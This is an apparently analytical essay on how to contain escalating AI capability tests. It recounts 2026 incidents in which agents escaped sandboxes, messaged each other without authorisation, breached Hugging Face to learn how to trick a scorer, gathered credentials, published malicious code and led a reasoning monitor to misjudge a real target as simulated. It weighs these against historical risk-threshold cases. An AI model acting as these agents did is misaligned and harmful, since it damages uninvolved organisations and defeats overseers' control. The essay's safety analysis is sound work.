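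Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own test until 20 July.

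OpenAI had missed earlier chances. On 27 June an alert led staff to suspicious activity by agents in an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run could continue. A week later agents overloaded a shared internal service until it failed. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

### Why the agents kept going

The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents had found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

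Part of that gap is unsurprising, since an agent that finishes quickly has no reason to ask for help. But OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the discussion, and it had run some of them at far higher reasoning effort than its products allow. A persistent agent will try things its developers never considered when it has a hard task, plenty of time and no accepted way to stop.

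The agents were also pursuing something other than the task. Most had already produced the flag by cheating, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had found it. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, investigated independently and concluded, Forlini reports, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents found the flag, and the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

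Some agents strayed further from their instructions and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group, whether or not these helped with their own tasks. This is instrumental convergence in a real system. It supports the claim that agents will seek resources like these, but not the further claim, which Thorstad disputes, that doing so will lead to catastrophe.

METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI quotes agents that called the activity unethical and left. Another agent paused because Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued after a different agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A tester who ran that agent alone might have concluded that it respects limits. An escalating test therefore has to vary the number of agents and whether they can communicate, as well as the strength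 of the model and the length of the task.

### Protections that were missing

OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to find out the most that the models could do. It also left out the standard instructions and automatic reviews that guide the models in its products. Afterwards it built a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT.

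That is a large effect, but it would not have made the test safe. Suppose that agents attack surrounding systems in 20% of runs without these protections and 0.2% with them. One attempt at each of the 898 tasks would still have an 83% chance of producing at least one attack. The result also complicates measuring propensity, since the same model could look reckless or fairly well behaved depending on a few pages of instructions. Testers need to decide whether to measure what the model does in a product or what it does when somebody has removed the protections.

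OpenAI's failure to monitor these tests is harder to excuse, because it already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

Testers have a reason to remove a filter that refuses dangerous requests, because it changes the result of a capability test. A monitor that the agent cannot see doesn't affect the result until somebody acts on an alert, so OpenAI could have kept watching its models while measuring their full abilities.

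OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The company now requires monitoring whenever it gives a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol access to tools during training or testing. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

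### Similar failures elsewhere

OpenAI's agents got round a barrier, whereas in Anthropic's four incidents a misconfiguration had left no barrier in place. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents in July, none of the affected organisations had noticed them.

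Anthropic blames the episode on recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Researchers replayed the episode from various points and edited the record to make the evidence plainer. The model became more likely to admit that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped by itself after realising that its target was real, but in most replays it continued. Anthropic found no sign that the models were coordinating, hiding their actions or pursuing goals of their own.

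On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, both in evaluations and in internal use. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chose not to put a barrier between its tests and the internet because it wanted to test models under the conditions a real attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models.

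In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Some tasks contained mistakes that led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going outside the exercise, but it also went outside in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

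AISI (2026) later replayed the scenario in simulation and found that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. A warning in the instructions therefore cannot replace a barrier. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found similar problems in models from other companies, though they were worse in Mythos 5.

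Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test, according to DHInsights. Google confirmed a similar failure, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies.

None of these incidents was a catastrophe. They happened in cybersecurity tests, so the agents had instructions to break into something, and their mistake was partly about what they were allowed to attack. None of the tests raised goal-directedness step by step to find where danger begins. OpenAI's finding about reasoning effort comes closest to a data point from such an experiment, and the company obtained it by accident.

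### Why a test is not a passive measurement

Qinghua Lu of Australia's research agency CSIRO points out that an agent, unlike ordinary software, changes its approach during a test when it is failing. It can plan again, write a new tool, look elsewhere or ask another agent for help. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, describes this as optimisation during the test. Testers give the agent an outcome to reach and leave it to find a route, and every failed attempt adds pressure to find another one. If the intended route is closed, a way out of the sandbox may become the best way to reach the outcome.

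A harder test is also more dangerous, even if the model stays the same. Testers add to the danger when they relax protections to see behaviour that those protections would suppress. They do this with a newly trained model, whose abilities they know least about. In normal use, by contrast, a company releases a model with its protections on and after seeing test results.

An escalating test combines all of these risks. A decision that was reasonable at one step can also become unsafe at a later one. AISI, for example, had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

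### What realism costs and what it buys

Testers wanted live internet access and real tools because an artificial setting can give misleading results. A model may fail in a mock-up because the mock-up lacks something available in the real world. It may also behave well because it recognises the test. Sealing the test off protects outsiders but makes both errors more likely.

The 2026 incidents complicate this trade-off. People can excuse a model that attacks a simulated company by saying it knew nobody would be hurt. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Each time, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had first written that the setting was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real settings. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers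 still treat such behaviour as important evidence, because models often give poor reasons for believing that a target is fake.

A sealed test with a convincing simulated target could probably have revealed Mythos 5's recklessness without exposing anyone to it. The model attacked both in simulations and on the real internet, and its behaviour hardly changed when researchers strengthened the evidence that the target was real. Realism would matter far more for the agent that Cohen describes, which behaves well whenever it suspects a test. But that kind of agent is also the least safe to give a live connection for the sake of realism.

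If models often meet realistic companies that turn out to be simulated, they may also learn to assume that the next one is fake. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause, so this is only a possibility. It would be a good reason to ensure that containment never depends on what the model believes about its surroundings.

### What a safer test would need

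Lu proposes an outer boundary that the testers enforce independently of the sandbox. It is meant to protect outsiders when the protections inside have failed or the testers have deliberately relaxed them. The agent and any other AI that helps run the test must be unable to alter the boundary. Someone should also use separately collected evidence to check that it blocks what it should.

Lu gives a reason to think such a boundary could hold against an agent smarter than its builders. Blocking a connection to the internet does not require understanding why the agent wants one, just as a locked door works without knowledge of the burglar's plans. However, OpenAI also had a rule against internet access and had tested the sandbox. Enforcing that simple rule depended on a complicated computer system. An outer boundary helps most if it has few connections to anything else and does not share a weakness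 with the inner one.

Testers can place simulated targets between the two boundaries, so that an agent that leaves its sandbox has something to interact with and they can watch what it does next. Lu would let the run continue after an escape, because the agent's behaviour from then on may be the most informative part.

Testers would need to decide beforehand when such a run must end, because people in the middle of an expensive test tend to find reasons to continue. Lu suggests stopping if the outer boundary comes under threat, the run reaches an agreed limit or the testers can no longer monitor it properly. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents were exchanging messages and probing the network, but had no rule that made this a reason to stop.

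The rule should also depend on the agent's actions rather than its explanations. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the target was simulated. Stopping the agent may not be enough, since it may have started other programs or passed work to other agents, which would also have to be stopped. A shutdown also can't undo what has already happened on somebody else's computer.

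Tasks need to be solvable, so that a mistake in the test does not push an agent towards breaking out. AISI now checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. An agent also needs a permitted way to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it tried and failed to abort its task. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

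A test of goal-directedness can't always follow the advice to use solvable tasks, because testers want to see what an agent does when it is stuck. Anthropic has since added to its checks a deliberately impossible hacking task, in which the only solution lies outside the permitted area. Such tasks should run behind the strongest barriers and use only simulated targets. The permitted exit also matters more in these tasks, because if an agent has no way to stop, testers can't tell whether it is unusually persistent or merely has nothing else to do.

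### Whether to end such tests or run them better

The case for ending these tests is that some of the world's most experienced testers failed to contain one, and the failure harmed Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part. OpenAI's repairs in early July lasted about a day. Critics can reasonably expect future repairs to address the previous escape but miss the next one, especially if the models improve faster than the barriers.

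Outsiders may not hear about an attack like the one described in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien judge that it probably fell below the reporting thresholds in existing state laws, so the public depends on companies to disclose such attacks voluntarily. They recommend standard reporting rules for models that companies use internally, and safety cases for high-stakes deployment.

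These failures show that the tests were badly contained, but they don't show that containment is impossible, because most of the problems had ordinary remedies. OpenAI had monitors but did not run them. Anthropic's partner could have checked whether its test environment was actually sealed. AISI could have restricted internet access, as it already did in its other evaluations. Much of this is now in official guidance.

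Ending the tests would also have left much of the danger in place, because OpenAI's agents first exchanged unauthorised messages, and first reached the internet without permission, during training in May. A company that stopped testing but went on training would still have faced the risk and would have lost a chance to discover it. Cohen's ban covers training as well, so the incidents support it more than they support a rule that forbids only the tests.

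AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs its tests. It resumed most of its testing at the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are not stopping either, despite their pauses.

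For models like those of July 2026, a pause followed by better tests looks like the right response, because Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and rebuild its servers, and investigators could read what the agents had written. This reasoning gets weaker as an escalating test approaches the level of goal-directedness it is meant to detect. At that level, a single escape might do irreparable damage, and testers would be relying on barriers they had tried only against weaker agents.

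## Whether analysis can find a danger threshold before a test reaches it

Testers who have tried their barriers only against weaker agents need to know how close the next test will come to the danger threshold. Physicists and doctors have faced similar problems before risky experiments, and some worked out the answer in advance while others were confident but wrong.

### Predicting when the first reactor would start

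In late 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium among them, under a sports stadium in Chicago. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei. Let *k* be the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. If *k* is below 1, every chain of reactions dies out. If it is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Fermi wanted to cross that threshold, but not by accident, because the pile was in the middle of a city.

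Uranium gives off a few neutrons without any help. Below the threshold, each of these leads on average to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

neutrons. This total, the multiplication, shoots up near the threshold, so it is awkward to extrapolate. Its inverse is simply 1 − *k*, which falls to zero in a straight line.

| *k* | Multiplication | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
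| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | no limit | 0 |

Someone who has measured only the first three rows can lay a ruler along the inverses and find the threshold without going there.

Fermi could not read *k* directly off the pile. As Fermi (1952) describes in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre each night and measured its radioactivity in the morning, which told them how intense the neutrons were. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this intensity. The result had to fall to zero at the critical point. It was 390 when the pile had 15 layers and 149 when it had 36. A straight line through pairs of Fermi's readings gives these predictions:

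| Layers at which the team took the two readings | Predicted critical layer |
|---|---|
| 29 and 36 | 49.0 |
| 36 and 41 | 50.6 |
| 41 and 47 | 53.8 |
| 47 and 51 | 54.7 |
| 51 and 54 | 55.8 |

The pile actually needed about 56 layers to sustain a reaction. The early predictions were several layers too low, which was the safe direction, and they improved as the pile grew. On 1 December, after the last layer went on, two of the physicists took more measurements. Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success* reports that they were certain the pile would sustain a reaction once the control rods came out, which it did the next day.

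Relying on calculation without these measurements would have been dangerous. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the United States Government's official account of the bomb project, the pile became critical at three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates. Those estimates were meant to ensure that the reactor would work, so they erred towards too much uranium. A team that trusted them and stopped measuring would have passed the threshold with a quarter of the pile still to build.

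Fermi also had time to react. With all the neutron-absorbing cadmium strips removed, *k* was only about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled about once a minute because a small share of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Reinserting any one strip was enough to stop the reaction.

Reactor operators still use the method. The US Department of Energy training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* tells them to plot the inverse as they withdraw the control rods. They usually don't know how strong their neutron source is, so they compare each count with an earlier one. They don't need an absolute scale because they know from theory that the plotted number reaches zero at the threshold.

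### What the theory contributed

Someone who didn't know the theory would have seen no sign of a threshold in the trend of Fermi's raw readings. The foil gave 850 counts a minute at layer 41 and 1,940 at layer 47. If the count had kept growing by the same percentage per layer, it would have reached about 5,100 at layer 54 and 7,700 at layer 57. The actual count at layer 54 was 12,400, and by layer 57 the reaction could grow without limit.

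Fermi knew to plot the inverse of the neutron count because physicists understood how neutrons multiply and had tested that understanding on smaller structures that could not become critical. An AI tester who has recorded how often each of several models uses a stray password has only the equivalent of the raw counts. There is no theory for converting them into a quantity that reaches zero at the danger threshold.

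### Showing that a threshold is out of reach

Physicists sometimes need to show only that an experiment cannot cross a threshold, which can be easier than finding the threshold. During the Second World War, some people working on the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei react with each other. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared the energy these reactions would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The reactions could spread only if they released more energy than the air lost.

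They didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they chose the most dangerous value they could justify, based on the size of the nuclei. They made similarly pessimistic assumptions about how much energy each reaction would release and how much of it would stay in the air. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

Just above 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and if one had, a further cooling effect would have widened the margin. The three physicists still called for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Their report dates from 1946, a year after the first bomb test, but physicists on the project had studied the question before the test.

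The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, raised similar fears. Critics worried that its collisions might create black holes, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of the same. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, the LHC Safety Assessment Group (2008) replied partly that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth, the Sun and other bodies for billions of years, sometimes with more energy than the LHC can produce, and those bodies still exist. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that defenders of RHIC, an earlier collider on Long Island, had made a similar argument based on the Moon's survival.

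This argument is complicated by the fact that anything a cosmic ray creates by hitting the Moon will be moving fast and might pass straight through, while two beams that collide head-on could create something slow enough to stay in the Earth. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how physicists dealt with this problem. For strangelets, they considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space, whose products would eventually reach stars. For black holes, they considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes.

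In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the argument that the Earth's survival shows accelerators are safe. Even if such disasters were common, only people on planets that had escaped them would be able to check, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year, but by then RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

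### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the calculation is right. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million, which is 100 times the original estimate.

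Making the official estimate smaller barely lowers the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who studied the LHC's safety, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing the example's one in a billion with that figure would lower the total risk by about 1%.

Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if readers checked them all as closely as those in the top journals. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but an influential analysis of strangelets at RHIC took about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole analysis about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

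It is much harder to estimate how likely disaster would be if the argument failed. One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so holding on to the pencil seems just as risky. That answer is less reassuring for AI, because instrumental convergence describes a way a capable agent could do great harm, even if Thorstad is right that nobody has shown it would.

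The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and flaws then add only one in 10 billion to the risk in the example. The LHC's defenders gave three reasons not to fear black holes. According to theory, the holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays make. If they neither evaporated nor somehow kept their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

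Nobody claims a risk of one in a billion for a test of a frontier AI model, but the arguments are also much more likely to be flawed. Suppose a safety case puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.05%, below a limit of 0.1%. If the case has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk is 5% if it does, the total risk is about 0.55%, more than five times the limit. To stay within the limit, the developers would need to be 99% sure that their argument was sound. Few could honestly claim to be that sure, since in 2026 some of the best-equipped testers were wrong about whether their tests were sealed.

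### Margins that measured the wrong thing

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons, about twice what its designers expected. The usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues repeat, is that the designers left out reactions involving lithium-7, a form of lithium in the fuel.

That explanation is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that in modern calculations at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, lithium-7 contributed only a small part of the yield. Colleagues at a second weapons laboratory got similar results from their own calculations. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original predictions had some other fault, perhaps in how they treated materials under extreme pressure, but think that nobody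 may ever know the real reason. Experts misunderstood the failure for decades, which strengthens the general point about flawed arguments.

The larger explosion was also not a complete surprise. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) show in *Castle Bravo* that the designers had calculated that the yield could reach about 15 megatons, and that the people running the test based their safety plans on the highest possible yield. One of the scientists in charge insisted on keeping aircraft far enough away for an even bigger explosion, which may have saved lives.

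This margin for yield was sensible, but it did not protect the people on nearby atolls. Radioactive fallout reached them within hours, and about 665 islanders received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached inhabited atolls even if the yield had been as expected, because the size of the cloud depends only weakly on the size of the explosion.

A drug trial in London in 2006 failed in a similar way. TGN1412 was an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by stimulating certain immune cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight each week for four weeks, so doctors gave six healthy volunteers 0.1 mg per kilogram, a dose 500 times smaller. All six began to fall gravely ill within minutes and ended up in intensive care (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*).

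The monkeys seemed a good guide because the drug bound to the same receptor in both species. Researchers did not propose a probable cause until 2010, according to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*. In people, the drug also activates a kind of memory cell that can release large amounts of inflammatory chemicals. In these monkeys, the same cells lack the receptor, according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*. A smaller dose could not make up for this difference, because the monkeys would not have had this reaction at any dose.

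There had been some warning signs. The monkeys' levels of a few inflammatory chemicals had risen moderately, and the trial's documents mentioned a possible dangerous reaction. The doctors also dosed the volunteers so close together that they gave the drug to the sixth after the first had begun to react. Waiting after each volunteer would have protected most of them, even without a better understanding of the drug.

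Waiting works only if harm appears soon enough. Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B that seemed safe in animals at a hundred times the human dose. A pilot study in 43 patients lasted two or four weeks and initially revealed no liver damage. In the 13th week of the next trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. Doctors took every patient off the drug, but seven more developed severe liver damage, and five of them died.

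These failures are a warning to AI developers who rely on a safety margin. An alarm set at 56% of the danger level, as in the earlier quarterly-testing example, leaves a margin of less than twofold. In London, even a 500-fold margin was useless because something other than the dose made the difference. Similarly, a longer task horizon may matter less than a new ability to recognise tests or to organise other agents.

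### How goal-directedness compares

The successful predictions relied on some combination of four things: a relevant variable that testers could measure before they reached the danger, a well-tested law for predicting the outcome, a similar event that had already occurred in nature, or a danger that developed slowly enough for people to stop it.

| Case | Measured variable | Tested law | Natural precedent | Slow onset |
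|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago reactor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Igniting the atmosphere | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| LHC | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Castle Bravo | No | Partly | No | No |
| TGN1412 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Strongly goal-directed AI | Partly | No | Partly | Sometimes |

AI developers can measure things like training compute, task length and rates of bad behaviour, but they can't use these measurements to work out how far they are from danger. With the right theory, they might not need a standard unit of goal-directedness, since reactor operators can estimate how close a reactor is to criticality by comparing one neutron count with another.

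Groups of agents may offer the closest equivalent to Fermi's *k*. In the attack on Hugging Face, about 700 agents joined in after exchanging messages. If each agent that starts to misbehave draws in *k* others on average, one such agent would lead to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) misbehaving agents. That total would be 2 at a *k* of 0.5 and 10 at a *k* of 0.9. At a *k* of 1, the misbehaviour would keep spreading until no agents were left to join. Testers could estimate *k* in small groups behind strong barriers and track it as they made the tasks harder.

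However, agents can have new ideas, unlike neutrons. One agent might post a much better plan or a more persuasive message, and *k* could jump from 0.5 to 2 without passing through the values in between. The method would also find only the point at which misbehaviour spreads, whether or not that misbehaviour is dangerous. For example, seven hundred agents refusing to stop work on a puzzle would be well past that point but fairly harmless.

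There is no tested law for goal-directedness either. Van der Weij and colleagues' theory of which traits spread during training is a start. But to find a danger threshold, researchers would need a law that connects such traits to the harm an agent does and still holds for models stronger than the ones they tested it on.

The best natural precedent is AI that people already use. If millions of customers have run a model on day-long tasks with internet access without a catastrophe, one more such run is unlikely to cause one. But an escalating test deliberately goes beyond this range, to models stronger than any that customers have tried. Physicists had a more reassuring precedent for the LHC, because some cosmic rays have more energy than anything it would produce. Ambitious people are a weaker precedent for AI, since they need sleep, depend on other people's cooperation and can't copy themselves.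 Tegmark and Bostrom's correction applies here too, because nobody would be left to study the record if AI had destroyed the world.

The danger could appear quickly or slowly. With its current monitors, OpenAI might have had a day's warning of the attack on Hugging Face, far longer than Fermi had. But an agent that waits until its developers have released it would be more like the drug fialuridine, which looked safe for longer than the pilot study lasted.

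An AI agent that recognises a test can also produce a low reading on purpose, a difficulty that none of the physical cases had. Fermi could trust a low reading because neutrons behave the same whether or not anyone is counting them.

### Whether these comparisons mislead

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares a self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, progress dies out, and if it leads to more than one, progress accelerates. The comparison explains how a small change could have a sudden effect. It does not show where the threshold is, or that there must be one, because improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

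In 2025 Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of advanced AI, as physicists had calculated the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Companies would at least have to state their assumptions, which others could then challenge. But Konopinski and colleagues could set an upper limit on how readily nitrogen reacts, and nobody can yet set such a limit for an AI's motives. A company's figure might look as rigorous as a physics calculation but rest on a series of guesses, and the chance that one of them was badly wrong would then matter more than the figure itself.

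Some critics think that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from the harm that AI already does. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that catastrophic risks deserve attention because the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This principle is a good reason to investigate a danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is large.

A more practical objection is that the famous cases are unrepresentative. Doctors regularly give new drugs to volunteers without a law that predicts exactly what will happen, and people remember the TGN1412 trial because such disasters are rare. On this view, developers could follow good medical practice by starting with one copy of a new model, waiting long enough for problems to appear, and only then running more.

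Testing one copy first would be an easy improvement on starting hundreds of agents at once, although it would reveal nothing about how a group behaves. Medicine is a better model for some AI tests than for others. Drug trials are acceptable without a complete theory of how the drug works because a failure harms only a few people who agreed to take part, and doctors can stop the trial. A test of a weak agent on a sealed computer also does limited harm if it fails and can be stopped, but testers can't count on either with an agent that might permanently escape human control.

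The atmosphere calculation suggests a more promising use of analysis. Konopinski and colleagues assumed the worst behavior of nitrogen that physics allowed and showed that the fire still could not spread, so they didn't need to know how nitrogen actually behaves. A control argument likewise assumes the worst about an agent's goals and persistence, so developers who can make one for a test don't need to know the danger threshold for that test.

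Developers still need an upper limit on what the agent can do. If the agent runs on a computer with no physical connection to any network, physics sets part of that limit, because the agent can't send data over a network connection that doesn't exist, however persistent it is. It could still try to persuade someone to connect the computer. If the agent has passwords, internet access and months to work, setting the limit would require knowing every method of attack that a stronger model might discover, and nobody knows how to calculate that.
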